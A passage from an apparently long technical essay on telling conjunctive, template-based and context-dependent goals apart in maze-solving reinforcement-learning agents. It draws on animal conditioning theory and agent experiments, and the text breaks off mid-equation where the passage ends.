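similarity = (elements shared)² / (elements in the old pattern × elements in the new one)

After training with the tone and light together, the tone alone has a similarity of 1² / (2 × 1) = 1/2 to the compound, so the response to it should be λ/2. Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts the same response for equally noticeable cues. Training on one compound and then testing a part of it therefore can't distinguish the basic forms of the two theories.

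### Conjunctive goals and stored templates

Applied to an agent, Pearce's theory describes something like a stored template, a record of the training object that the agent compares with whatever it sees. A template and a conjunctive goal predict different behaviour, although both concern the whole object.

One difference is in how partial matches fare. Suppose training used a yellow line, worth 8 to the agent, and the test adds a yellow gem, a red line and a red gem. A yellow gem shares one of its two features with a yellow line, so its similarity is 1² / (2 × 2) = 1/4 (less than the tone's 1/2, because the gem replaces a feature and doesn't just remove it). The three accounts then give these values, assuming that yellow and the line are worth the same when valued separately:

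| Object | Separate values | Conjunctive goal | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Yellow gem | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Red line | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Red gem | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction (d) | 0 | 8 | 4 |

The template produces a positive interaction without a conjunctive goal. Unlike a conjunctive goal, it also gives an agent some reason to go to partial matches.

The other difference concerns features that never varied in training. If every training line was the same size, the template may include size as a third feature. A larger yellow line would then match on only two of the three features, and its value would fall to 4/9 of 8, or about 3.6. An agent with a conjunctive goal for yellow lines would go to the larger line as readily as to one of the original size, because it is still a yellow line. Varying a feature that seems irrelevant is therefore a good way to tell a template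 from a conjunctive goal.

### Negative patterning

Separate values for the tone and the light cannot handle negative patterning, in which food follows either one alone but does not come when both or neither are present. Animals can learn this pattern.

To see why separate values fail, let c be the strength of the response with no cue, and let a and b be the values of the tone and the light. Suppose the animal responds whenever the total exceeds some threshold t. It should respond to either cue alone, so

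c + a > t and c + b > t

It should not respond to neither or to both, so

c < t and c + a + b < t

Adding the first two inequalities gives 2c + a + b > 2t, and adding the last two gives 2c + a + b < 2t. These can't both be true. The same argument works for any response that rises with the total, so changing the scale does not remove the contradiction. This is a crossover interaction, since the light raises the response when the tone is absent and lowers it when the tone is present.

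Wagner and Rescorla (1972) dealt with this by adding a cue that exists only when the two others occur together. If each cue alone reaches λ, the added cue must reach −2λ to cancel them, which is the d term in the value formula. Pearce's theory doesn't need an added cue. The separate patterns settle at 2λ each and the combined pattern at −2λ. Because each separate pattern is half similar to the combined one, the response is λ for either cue alone and zero for both together. Harris (2010), in *The arguments of associations*, proposes a solution that doesn't represent the combination. He assumes that when two stimuli appear together, each suppresses some of the other's elements. If the suppressed elements are the ones that carry the value, the animal responds to either cue alone but not to both together.

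Harris's solution shows that whether values add up depends on the list of features. An agent's behaviour may not fit any sum over "yellow" and "line", yet fit a simple sum over whatever its network detects. So although a large d shows that the values of the researcher's features don't add up, the agent may not represent their combination.

Experiments on animals have not settled which theory is right. According to Pearce and Bouton, Redhead and Pearce (1995) gave pigeons food after A and after B and C together, but not after all three. Under Pearce's rule, the triple is more similar to the pair (2/3) than to A alone (1/3), so the pair should be harder than A to tell from the triple, and it was. Rescorla and Wagner's rule predicts the opposite. But Myers (2001), in *A comparison of the Rescorla-Wagner and Pearce models*, studied related problems using rabbits' eyelid responses, and the results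 favoured Rescorla and Wagner. Pearce and Bouton see good reasons to believe that animals learn about whole patterns, but say it is too early to tell whether they always do or sometimes learn about separate elements.

An agent that has only earned reward for one coloured shape has a much easier task than an animal facing negative patterning. Separate values for colour and shape are enough to solve the agent's task, so if it does value the combination, this must come from how its network learns.

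### Evidence from maze agents

Brown and Young's crossed test of 24 coloured shapes is the best evidence so far on how much agents value combinations of features. Each agent moved through 8 × 8 mazes, which it saw as images, and got +1 for reaching its goal object and −0.1 for every other step. The training objects were black, red and blue crosses, diamonds, pluses and rings. Of the 298 agents, 12 trained on a single goal object, 96 trained on one goal object and then on a second, and 190 had an unrewarded distractor object in at least one stage of training.

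Brown and Young scored the objects by assuming that the difference between two scores determines the log-odds of choosing one object over the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequently reached object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This supports the log-odds scale for these agents, at least as an approximation. It does not show whether the values of features add, because an object's score can include any amount of interaction.

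#### How far separate values get

A second set of fits bears on this more directly. For each pair of objects, a model predicts how often the agent will reach one object, the other or neither. The loss measures how far the predictions lie from the observed shares, with 0 as a perfect match. These are the average losses:

| Model | Numbers fitted | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |
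| Separate feature values, predicted from training | 12 | 0.1765 |
| The same, plus pairwise terms | 67 | 0.1605 |
| Separate feature values that can spill over between features | 57 | 0.1513 |
| Best separate feature values for each agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| A free value for every object, for each agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

The last two models use values fitted to each agent's choices, whereas the three above them predict choices from the agent's training. Replacing equal chances with a free value for every object lowers the loss by 0.2758. Separate feature values lower it by 0.2432, or 88% as much. So the appeal of a red cross to these agents is approximately the appeal of red plus the appeal of a cross.

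We can't take the other 12% as the value of combinations, because the model with free values fits 24 numbers per agent and the additive one fits 10. Extra parameters can only improve the fit to the same data. Brown and Young tested the per-object scores on held-out pairs but did not test the additive values this way, so the two can't be compared fairly.

Overfitting to random variation probably explains little of the gap, though. One of the 10 additive numbers is redundant, which leaves 15 extra numbers per agent in the larger model. If additive values were exactly right, chance differences between episodes would let those 15 numbers lower the average loss by only about 0.0003, but the observed drop is 0.0326. The gap is likely to have a systematic cause, but that cause need not be a goal. Accidental contact alone can create an interaction in log-odds, as it did for the adding agent. Even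 free values leave a loss of 0.0921, and chance would leave at most about 0.01, so these agents' choices depend on something that no score per object can express. The extra numbers may be partly fitting that dependence.

The average also covers 298 agents, so a few with strongly conjunctive goals would barely affect it.

#### The model with pairwise terms

Brown and Young also tried predicting choices from training with a model that includes pairwise terms, the equivalent of d. To limit the number of parameters, they used a "diagonal" version, in which each feature affects only itself. Pairwise terms help under this restriction, reducing the loss from 0.1765 for the additive model to 0.1605. Their best model has a lower loss, 0.1513, but the comparison isn't a fair test of interactions, because that model allows what they call feature confusion, where training on one feature changes the value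 of another, and the pairwise model does not.

They also help on training histories held out of the fitting, where the loss is 0.1637 with them and 0.1786 without them, with standard errors of about 0.003. So the improvement doesn't come only from having 67 parameters instead of 12. Also, 21 of the 45 terms for pairs of different features never apply, because they pair two colours or two shapes and an object has exactly one of each.

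The result is less clear when the loss ignores the "neither" outcome and counts only the preference between the two objects. That loss is 0.0856 with pairwise terms and 0.0823 without, which reverses the ranking. On the three other measures that Brown and Young report, the pairwise model stays slightly ahead. They describe the ranking of models as consistent across all measures, which is true of the best model but not of this pair. Pairwise terms probably help mostly to predict whether an agent goes to anything at all. This would make sense if agents went to the exact object from training more readily than its separate features suggest, and it would be weak evidence for a modest positive d. Nobody has tried pairwise terms together with feature confusion, so it's unknown whether they would improve the best model.

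#### What the agents valued

The best model gives each feature a separate value. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains to convergence on a red cross, the fitted model gives values of 1.43 for a red cross, 0.90 for a blue cross, 0.35 for a red ring and −0.18 for a blue ring, where doing nothing is worth 0. The agent therefore values a blue cross above a red ring, though both match the goal in one feature. The feature values add exactly because the model requires them to. Features differed a lot in how strongly they drove generalisation. Crosses were the strongest and black, the colour of the maze walls, was the weakest. After training on a red diamond, an agent strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds.

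Agents trained in two stages showed something like blocking. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, and it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young point out that their model closely resembles Rescorla and Wagner's, and that Pearce's theory departs from it. But blocking doesn't favour either theory, because Pearce's also predicts that an agent that already values the red diamond would find the red cross partly familiar and have less to learn about it.

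The average scores that Brown and Young report for each feature can mislead if an agent values combinations of features. A shape's average covers four objects and a colour's covers six. An agent that valued red crosses at V and all other objects at zero would average V/4 for crosses and V/6 for red. These averages would wrongly suggest that it valued each feature separately and cared more about shape. Additive values fit well, so it is unlikely that many of these agents had such a goal, but the averages alone could not have ruled it out.

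The study has other limits, most of which Brown and Young acknowledge. They used only convolutional networks, which prior work has found to favour shape over colour, and one training algorithm. They trained each agent with one seed, although they argue that having many agents with similar training histories serves a similar purpose to repeating seeds. They crossed only colour and shape, so their results are of little help in predicting what happens with colour and position, since position depends on the maze as much as on the object.

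### Testing for a conjunctive goal

#### Ranking partial matches

An agent with a purely conjunctive goal has no reason to prefer one partial match to another, or a partial match to an object with neither feature. If two such objects are equally far away, it should reach each about half the time, apart from any habit of turning one way. If the agent's goal were one of Brown and Young's 24 objects, this would be true of 253 of the 276 pairs, since only 23 include that object.

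An early test of how an agent ranks partial matches offered it a yellow gem and a red line. If the agent had a purely conjunctive goal of reaching yellow lines, it would have chosen the gem about 50% of the time, but Langosco and colleagues observed 89%. Even allowing for the advantage that gems had in shrunken images, the agent's goal was probably not purely conjunctive. This does not show that d was zero, because an agent with (5, 1, 4) would also prefer the yellow gem, as would one with a template that gave colour more weight than shape.

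A complete ranking must also include the fourth object, the red gem. If the yellow gem and the red line both beat the red gem, then a and b are positive. If neither does, the goal looks conjunctive, as long as the exit is poor enough to keep the rates well above the floor.

#### New levels of each feature

Replacing red with a colour the agent has never seen, such as green or orange, helps to distinguish a conjunctive rule from similarity to a template. If the agent's goal is conjunctive and its notion of yellow is sharp, an orange line is worth nothing to it. If the agent instead values objects by their degree of similarity to a template, an orange line should be worth more than a green one, because it looks more like the original. If the agent adds separate values for colour and shape, a given change in colour should reduce the value of a line and a gem equally.

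It is hard to know which objects an agent treats as similar. Brown and Young tested green objects and two shapes that no agent had trained on, a filled circle and a hollow diamond. Training on filled diamonds raised the value of filled circles but had almost no effect on the value of hollow diamonds. These agents seem to have responded more to whether a shape was filled in than to its outline, whereas people would probably group the two diamonds together. If the researchers had assumed that a hollow diamond was a near match for a filled one, they might have concluded from its low value that the agents wanted only the exact object they had trained on.

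For this reason, it's best to test several new levels of each feature, and to vary something that should be irrelevant, such as size or orientation. If the agent still goes to the object when its size changes but not when its colour or shape does, that fits a conjunctive goal. If the agent stops going to the object after any change, that fits a template, though it could also mean that the network no longer detects the object well enough to steer towards it. Testing whether the agent can still reach the altered object by a short route in an otherwise empty maze would check for this.

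#### What the agent will pay

The most direct measure is how far the agent will travel for a full match. A researcher puts a full match and a partial match in the same maze, moves the full match further away, and finds the distance at which the agent chooses each half the time. If every extra step costs the agent 1 unit of value, the values in the table of yellow and red lines and gems give these distances:

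| Comparison | Separate values | Conjunctive goal | Template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra steps for a yellow line over a yellow gem | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Extra steps for a yellow gem over a red gem | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The first row shows how much being a line adds to a yellow object, and the second shows how much being yellow adds to a gem. The two rows sum to 8 in every column, which is the distance for a yellow line over a red gem. A researcher can measure that distance directly to check that the agent's choices are consistent. To get d, the researcher also measures the distance for a red line over a red gem and subtracts it from the first row. This gives 0, 8 and 4 for the three columns.

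Measuring each feature's value in steps puts all the values in the same unit, which avoids much of the argument about scales. This assumes that each extra step reduces the agent's return by the same amount. Brown and Young's agents trained with a discount of 0.95 per step, which makes a reward ten steps away worth about 60% of an immediate one, so for agents like these a detour should reduce the return less when both objects are already far away. Repeating the comparison at several distances would reveal this. If the features are colour and position, moving the object away also takes it out of the corner, so the researcher should leave the objects where they are and change where the agent starts.

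## Does one feature change what the agent is after?

We can regroup the value formula from the conjunctive case, a·x + b·y + d·x·y, in two ways without changing anything it predicts:

value = x·(a + d·y) + b·y

value = y·(b + d·x) + a·x

In the upper line, yellow is worth a when the object lies elsewhere and a + d when it lies in the corner, so position changes how much the agent cares about colour. In the lower line, colour changes how much it cares about the corner. In the worked table a and b are both 0, and three descriptions that sound different come to the same thing:

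| Description of the agent | Value of an object |
|---|---|
| Wants yellow when it is in the corner | y · (d·x) |
| Wants the corner when it is yellow | x · (d·y) |
| Wants yellow in the corner | d · (x·y) |

Each expression equals d when the object has both features and 0 otherwise. Measuring how many steps the agent will walk for each object won't help choose between them, because it only improves the estimates of a, b and d. Anyone who claims that position changes the agent's goal needs a reason from outside the table for treating position as the context and colour as what the agent is after.

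### What makes a feature a context

Survey researchers have a workable definition. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) considers surveys in which people choose between two described options, such as two candidates. The candidates' attributes differ between the options, while context variables, such as the wording of the question, describe the circumstances of the choice and are the same for both.

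In their model, a context variable appears only when multiplied by an attribute. Adding the same amount to both options doesn't affect the choice between them, so blue walls can change which object the agent prefers only by changing how much some attribute counts.

This is a reason to offer the agent two objects. If the choice is between one object and an exit, an agent that values all objects more in blue rooms will go to the object more often there, and a researcher could mistake that for a change of goal.

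Berrington de González and Cox draw a related distinction between primary factors, which are treatments or something like them, and intrinsic factors, which define the individual under study. A person might have drunk more or less coffee, but their sex is part of what defines them as a subject of the study. So it makes sense to ask how coffee affects the risk of Parkinson's disease in men and in women, but they think it is clearly not biologically sensible to ask how sex affects the risk at each level of coffee drinking. They add that the classification depends on the question, since smoking may be the treatment in one study and a background characteristic of the participants in another.

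To separate the two kinds of factor, it is better to ask what differs between the options open to the agent within one episode. The agent can go to the yellow object or the red one, but it usually can't choose the room. Asking what could have been different doesn't separate them, because with an agent the researcher sets everything, including the colour of the walls.

Rooms also resemble what Berrington de González and Cox call nonspecific factors, such as the centres in a medical trial. When an effect varies across centres, they recommend looking for features of the centres that explain the variation before treating it as random. In eleven studies of stressful life events and breast cancer, the combined odds ratio was 2.22 in the studies that adjusted for key confounders and 1.04 in those that did not. If an agent's preference for yellow varies from maze to maze, one can likewise check whether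 wall colour, size or layout explains the variation.

### Three kinds of position

"Position" can mean where the object lies, where the agent is, or which room they are both in. A researcher can vary all three separately, and each gives a different prediction:

| What matters to the agent | When it goes to a yellow object |
|---|---|
| The object's position | When the object lies in the corner, wherever the agent starts |
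| The agent's own position | When the agent is in the corner, wherever the object lies |
| The room | Anywhere in one kind of room, and nowhere in another |

Position is a feature of the option, not the context, because two objects in the same scene can lie in different places. The interaction in the worked table therefore looks more like a goal for a combination of features than a goal that changes with context. The goal could still change with context if an object in the corner makes the agent pursue yellow things in general. A test could place one yellow object in the corner and another elsewhere, equally far from the agent. An agent that seeks yellow objects that are in the corner should go to the first, while an agent that pursues any yellow object once the corner is occupied should have no preference.

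Because the agent's own position changes as it moves, an agent that pursues yellow only when the agent itself is near the corner might set off towards a distant yellow object, then stop pursuing it on the way and turn back. This would look like incompetence if the researcher recorded only what the agent reached. The CoinRun test that crossed the coin with the agent's progress along the level varied the agent's own position.

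The room stays the same for the whole episode, so it is the clearest example of a context. Suppose an agent goes to yellow objects in rooms with blue walls and to red objects in rooms with grey walls.

### Occasion setting in animals

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in animals since the early 1980s. A rat hears a tone, and food follows the tone only on trials that also include a light. Fraser and Holland (2019), in *Occasion Setting*, describe three things the rat might learn. It might associate the light with food and ignore the tone. It might learn that the light and tone together form a pattern that predicts food. Or it might associate the tone with food and learn that the light signals when food will follow the tone, which is called occasion setting. Leising, Nerz and colleagues, in *Are You Studying Occasion Setting?*, say its defining property is that one stimulus changes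 the value of another, independently of any direct control the first has over behaviour.

A rat can learn the task without showing which of these it learned, as *Loss of Hierarchical Control by Occasion Setters Following Lesions of the Prelimbic* points out. Ross and Holland (1981), as described by Fraser and Holland, found a way to tell. Rats respond to a light that predicts food by rearing up and then standing quietly with their heads in the food cup. They respond to a tone that predicts food by startling and jerking their heads. When the light and tone came on together, the rats reared, so they were responding to the light. When the light came before the tone, they jerked their heads during the tone, but they did not do this when the tone came without the light before it, so they were responding to the tone and the light affected whether they did.

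The order of the cues had other effects. Occasion setting was stronger when the light went off a few seconds before the tone began, although a gap before food usually weakens ordinary conditioning. Repeatedly showing the light without food after training reduced the response to the pair if the cues had come on together, but if the light had come first, it mostly kept its power over the response to the tone. In pigeons, however, Rescorla (1989) found occasion setting whether or not the cues came on together.

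The places where animals learn often work like occasion setters. A rat may learn that a tone brings food in one chamber, then learn that it no longer does in another, and respond to the tone again after leaving the second chamber. Bouton and Swartzentruber (1986) argued that this training turns the tone into a cue whose effect depends on the context. Places can also act as ordinary cues, or as both.

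#### Does the cue's power transfer?

If the light makes the rat respond more to everything, it should increase the response to any cue that predicts food. In many of Holland's experiments, it had no effect on a cue that the rats had learned about separately, but it had a substantial effect on the target of another occasion setter, a cue that predicted food only on some occasions. Bonardi's laboratory has consistently found less of this transfer. *US specificity of occasion setting* (Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings, 2012) also reports that an occasion setter trained with sucrose or oil produced more responding to a new cue for the same food than to one for the other food.

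Rats can learn that a light means food will follow one tone but not another, about as quickly as they learn either rule alone. A general increase in eagerness for food can't explain this.

People do not always show the expected transfer. *Failure of transfer of occasion setting between extinction contexts* reports three experiments on whether a place where one cue stopped predicting an outcome would also suppress responses to other cues that had stopped predicting an outcome. Balea, Nelson and colleagues (2020) ran four further experiments, reported in *Extinction contexts fail to transfer control*, and found neither this selective transfer nor suppression of responses to cues in general.

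#### A rival explanation

Pearce's theory, in which the animal stores whole patterns, explains much of this without occasion setting. When the light comes first, it is only a fading memory by the time food arrives, so the stored pattern consists mostly of the tone. The rat should therefore respond as it does to tones. Showing the light alone should make little difference, because it barely resembles the pattern. Replacing the tone with another cue should greatly reduce the response.

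Fraser and Holland acknowledge this and warn that passing two or three of the tests does not guarantee that one cue is modulating another. They also treat some results as evidence against stored patterns. For example, making the two cues more similar makes occasion setting less likely, although similar cues should be easier to combine into a pattern.

#### How a network could do it

An artificial network can implement occasion setting quite simply. In a model by Schmajuk and colleagues, which Fraser and Holland describe, the tone excites the response directly but also excites hidden units that suppress the response. The light inhibits those hidden units. A stripped-down version, with T and L as the strengths of the tone and the light, is

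response = T − max(0, T − w·L)

where w is how strongly the light inhibits the hidden unit. With w = 1, the tone alone gives 1 − 1 = 0, the light alone gives 0, and both together give 1 − 0 = 1. This is the same pattern as in the worked table. The tone and the light play different parts inside the network, yet at w = 1 the formula simplifies to whichever of T and L is smaller, so swapping them changes nothing.

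With w = 2 the four cells stay the same, but a half-strength light with a full tone gives a response of 1, while a half-strength tone with a full light gives 0.5. So an agent's responses to a faded colour and a faded context may differ even when its four-cell table is symmetrical. Such a difference would be weak evidence of which feature acts as the switch, because a network that detects the combination and is more sensitive to one feature could show it too.

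### Turning the tests on an agent

In a transfer test, the agent first learns in white rooms that green rings earn reward. It then enters a blue room, a grey room and a white room, each with a green ring and the same exit. If it goes to the ring more often in the blue room, blue walls probably make it pursue objects in general. If it goes to the ring equally often in all three, the effect of blue walls is specific to the objects it learned about in blue rooms. That result fits both a switch that turns on a goal for yellow things and a goal for the exact combination.

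Testing the agent with a new yellow object helps to separate these possibilities. If blue walls switch on a goal for yellow things in general, the agent should go to a yellow gem in a blue room and ignore it in a grey one. If it has stored the exact training scene, it should be less drawn to the gem than to the original object, even in the blue room. Negative results call for caution, because rats showed greater transfer after they had learned about several occasion setters. An agent that has learned only one such rule may not transfer it to new targets.

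The other test is to show the context first and then remove it. The episode starts in a room with blue walls, which turn grey before any object appears. If the agent then goes to the yellow object, its goal can't be a combination that has to be visible in a single image. A network that receives only the current image will fail this test whatever its goal is, so the researcher should first check that the agent can remember some other signal for as long as the gap lasts.

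Passing doesn't rule out a combination spread over time, such as "a yellow object after blue walls". *SSCC TD* applies temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, to experiments on conditioning. Its model represents each combination of cues as its own input, whether the cues arrive together or one after another. A learner of this kind can represent the whole sequence as a single input.

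Agents trained from different seeds may also pass different tests. People vary in this way even after identical training. Lee (2025) reports that when one cue signalled that another would not have its usual outcome, most participants learned something like occasion setting, but individuals differed substantially in what they learned about the first cue.

### What does the agent do in the other context?

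The most direct test is to put the agent in the other context and see whether it competently pursues something else. In a grey room, an agent with a context-dependent goal should take a short route to the red object and change course if the object moves. An agent whose only goal is a yellow object in a blue room has no target in the grey room, so it may wander, run out of time or take the exit.

An agent may head for the exit either because its goal has changed to "leave" or because it has nothing better to do. In the worked table, the agent could have taken the exit in most of the episodes without a full match, which fits both readings equally well. If the agent has no other goal in the other context, the two readings don't differ. Removing the exit or moving it far away, and adding several other objects, gives the agent a chance to show another goal.

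Even a clear switch from yellow to red is not enough. Suppose an agent values a yellow object in a blue room at 6, a yellow object in a grey room at 0, and a red object in any room at 3. It will go to yellow in blue rooms and red in grey ones, just like an agent that values red only in grey rooms. The way to separate them is to offer red without yellow. With the exit worth 1, the predictions are:

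| Scene | Red is always worth 3 | Red is worth 3 only in grey rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Blue room, yellow and red | Yellow | Yellow |
| Grey room, yellow and red | Red | Red |
| Grey room, red and an exit | Red | Red |
| Blue room, red and an exit | Red | Exit |

Only the last scene shows whether the value of red depends on the room. Without it, an agent that likes red and also seeks one combination of color and room would seem to have two goals and a switch between them. Researchers have described one maze-solving network as pursuing context-dependent goals, though competition between separate drives could also explain its behavior.

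### Does the agent try to bring the context about?

Another test is whether the agent will change its context. Put it in a grey room containing a red object, with a door to a blue room that contains a yellow one. Suppose yellow in a blue room is worth 6 to it, red in a grey room is worth 3, and each step subtracts 1. An agent that compares the two outcomes will go through the door if the yellow object is fewer than 3 steps farther away than the red one. An agent that pursues red for as long as it is in a grey room will go to the red object, however close the door is.

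In *Occasion setters attain incentive motivational value*, Fraser and Janak trained rats with a light and a tone, five seconds apart, and rewarded them only when the light came before the tone. Each cue also appeared alone equally often, without reward. The rats could then work for brief presentations of either cue, or both, with no food. They worked more for the light alone than for the tone alone, although the reward had followed both cues equally often and the tone had come closer to it in time.

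Fraser and Janak showed a separate group of rats the light alone for four sessions, until the rats had mostly stopped approaching the food port when it came on. These rats still worked for the light, and it still increased their response to the tone. A cue can therefore both change the effect of another cue and become something the animal seeks. An agent going through the door does not rule out the blue room being a switch, because the agent may have learned to value the room as well.

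An agent that stays in the grey room gives clearer evidence that it judges everything by its current goal, but only if it knows how doors work, so the researcher should first show that the agent will use a door to reach a red object.

### Is a context-dependent goal just a longer fixed goal?

There is an objection to this whole distinction. Let B be 1 in a blue room and 0 in a grey one. Then the agent that pursues yellow in blue rooms and red in grey ones acts on

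value = B · (value for being yellow) + (1 − B) · (value for being red)

This is one fixed function, so we could equally say that the agent's goal is always "a yellow object in a blue room or a red object in a grey room". We can restate any context-dependent goal this way, so saying that the goal changes might just be one way of describing the agent.

Dietrich and List's *Reason-Based Rationalization* (2013) describes the same two possibilities for decision-makers in general, explaining choices by the properties a person cares about. Someone whose choices depend on context may care about different properties in different contexts, or may care about properties that relate to the context itself. Their later paper, *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), contains the beginnings of a reply, which is that properties can recombine in new ways and so help predict choices in contexts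 nobody has observed.

In a white room, the fixed goal as stated above gives the agent no target, because it covers yellow objects only in blue rooms and red objects only in grey rooms. An agent with a switch must be in one state or the other, so it should competently pursue either yellow or red. In a blue-grey room, an all-or-nothing switch should make the agent pursue one colour at full strength, though perhaps not the same colour in every episode. If the agent instead values objects by how closely the scene matches either combination, both objects should appeal to it somewhat less, and it should take the exit more often.

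Tests in new rooms can't distinguish a fixed goal from one that switches with the room if a defender of the fixed goal can revise it after seeing the results. If the agent pursues red in white rooms, for example, the defender can redefine the goal as "yellow in a blue room or red in any other room". Whenever a switch has a definite setting for every possible room, some fixed goal predicts exactly the same choices. The two descriptions make different predictions only if researchers commit to a short list of properties before testing the new rooms. Even then, if the agent can't find its way around a new room, its behaviour there supports neither description. This problem is separate from the formal limits on predicting any agent from its behaviour.

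The choice of description also makes no practical difference if the agent will only encounter blue and grey rooms and can't move between them. Adding 100 to the value of everything in blue rooms changes none of its choices, because every option in the room gains the same 100. Its behaviour then shows how it ranks objects within each kind of room, but not whether it prefers one kind of room. Training without doors between rooms doesn't determine that preference either, so the researcher would have to add doors at test to learn whether the agent has a preference.

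## Could the agent be assigning attributes to the wrong object?

Explaining the interaction by a conjunctive or context-dependent goal assumes that the agent perceives the scene correctly, and it may not. An agent that wants yellow things would also produce the worked table (0.90 for a yellow object in the corner and 0.10 in the other three cells) if it recognised yellow objects only in the corner. Training would not have corrected this, because the yellow object was always in that corner and recognising yellow elsewhere would have earned no extra reward.

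### Three ways to miss a yellow object

To go to a yellow object, the agent's network has to register that an object is there (detection), tell its colour from other colours (discrimination) and connect that colour to the right object or place (binding). Any one of these can fail while the others work.

If the agent can't detect objects outside the corner, it misses a yellow object elsewhere, so it takes the exit and touches the object only by accident. It detects a red object in the corner but doesn't pursue it. These behaviors would produce exactly the results in the worked table.

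Now suppose the network detects objects everywhere but can tell yellow from red only in the corner. What happens elsewhere depends on how the agent treats an object of uncertain colour. If it ignores such objects, both rates elsewhere are 0.10, as in the worked table. If it treats half of them as yellow, the table becomes:

| | In the corner | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Red | 0.10 | 0.50 |

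The interaction contrast is still 0.80, because colour makes a difference of 0.80 in the corner and none elsewhere. But this is a crossover interaction, since moving an object into the corner raises the rate for yellow and lowers it for red. No change of scale can remove a crossover, yet an agent whose goal is yellow objects may still produce one if it perceives them poorly.

In a binding failure, the network detects that there is yellow in the image but not where it is. Yellow was always in the corner during training, so the agent heads for the corner whenever it detects yellow. When the yellow object is elsewhere, the agent walks to an empty corner and then leaves by the exit. Its choice rates are the same as if it had never detected the object, and only its route is different, so researchers should record the agent's paths as well as what it reached.

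An agent that pursues yellow things but sees them only in the corner has a different goal from one with the conjunctive goal of yellow things in the corner, even though both would behave the same in all four cells. If something improved the agents' perception, such as a sharper image, a larger object or further training, only the first would start to pursue yellow objects everywhere.

### A preference that was partly a failure to see

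The best-documented case of a perceptual effect being mistaken for a goal is a maze agent's choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The original agent received a 64 × 64 pixel image, shrunk from 512 × 512, so each square in the largest mazes was two or three pixels wide. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that, as a result, the line disappeared from the image about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. When the objects remained visible, they covered between one and four pixels.

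This matters for the original result, in which the agent reached the gem first in 89% of episodes. An agent with no preference might go to whichever object it can see and pick at random when it sees both or neither. If the two objects vanish independently, it will see both in 40% of episodes, only the gem in 40%, only the line in 10% and neither in 10%, so it will reach the gem first in 20 + 40 + 5 = 65%. Visibility alone therefore accounts for part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

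To remove the problem, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used 5 × 5 mazes without dead ends, so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. They measured competence by episode length. A trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object, while a random one took 96. To allow for the 20% rate of accidental contact, they treated a choice rate of 80% as a full preference.

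#### Which channel the agent reads

On a black background, a yellow line appears in the red and green colour channels, while a red line appears only in the red one. An agent that has learned to find the line through the green channel therefore can't detect a red line on black. It will go to a yellow gem instead of a red line, regardless of any shape preference, because the gem is the only object it can detect.

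Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by training 100 agents to reach a yellow line on black, then offering each one a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line with an R² of 0.56. So more than half of the variation in the apparent preference for colour over shape follows the colour channel an agent happened to use, which depends on the seed.

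They had expected a closer relationship, and some agents clearly responded to shape. One preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

An interaction can also arise because the agent reads only one color channel. Suppose an agent reads only the green channel, so it can see yellow objects but not red ones, and it likes lines somewhat more than gems. In a crossed test with an exit, it might go to a yellow line in 95% of episodes and a yellow gem in 60%, and touch red lines and red gems only by accident, in 10%. The interaction contrast is 0.35 in rates and about 2.5 in log-odds. The agent cares about the shape of everything it can see, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that it cares about shape only when the object is yellow.

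#### Results the channels do not explain

Some of the results remain unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line appears in only one colour channel, and expected no misgeneralisation. When they offered these agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each. A yellow line looks exactly like the training object in the red channel, so the agents that chose the gem must have been responding to something else, perhaps the green in the yellow line or the gem's shape.

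These agents also chose a red line over a blue or green one in more than 80% of episodes. That is above the level expected from a full preference, so they seem to have avoided the other line, possibly because they took it for a wall. An agent that perceives an object as an obstacle will touch it less often than agents usually do by accident.

Another group of 512 agents learned to reach a white line, which appears in all three channels. One of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than a random agent when both lines were a single pure colour. In a separate test with both objects invisible, some agents still took only 38 steps on average, so an agent that cannot detect an object may still find it by searching efficiently.

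Ramanauskas and Şimşek acknowledge that their maze may be too simple for agents to learn general concepts such as shape, and they expect more complex agents to show genuine preferences between colour and shape. Their experiments mostly concern detection and discrimination and did not test binding separately.

### Binding errors in people

Psychologists have long studied binding. In *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects*, Treisman and Schmidt (1982) note that people normally see a rose as red, its leaves as green and the vase as grey, and are seldom aware of getting the combination wrong. They propose that attention goes to one object at a time and joins the features found there. When people can't attend to each object in turn, they may combine features from different objects, an error called an illusory conjunction.

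*Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres* describes a version of the experiment in which people briefly see blue As and red Bs. They quite often report a blue B or a red A, and less often a green A or a blue D. Reporting a green A is an error of discrimination, because nothing in the display was green. A blue B has only features that were present, which suggests that people saw the features and joined them wrongly.

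According to *Illusory conjunctions*, recombination errors outnumbered the other kind only when people's attention was under load. It adds that the loaded and unloaded conditions also differed in how long people saw the display, how soon they reported it and how certain they were of where to look, so the role of attention is open to dispute. Comparing the two kinds of error is still useful for agents because it doesn't depend on any theory of attention.

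### Why a neural network might fail to bind

Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that ordinary networks struggle to combine information flexibly because training fixes how information flows through them. They illustrate this with a red apple and a green pear. If a network represents each object by adding a code for its colour to a code for its shape, and represents a scene by adding up its objects, then

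(red + apple) + (green + pear) = (green + apple) + (red + pear)

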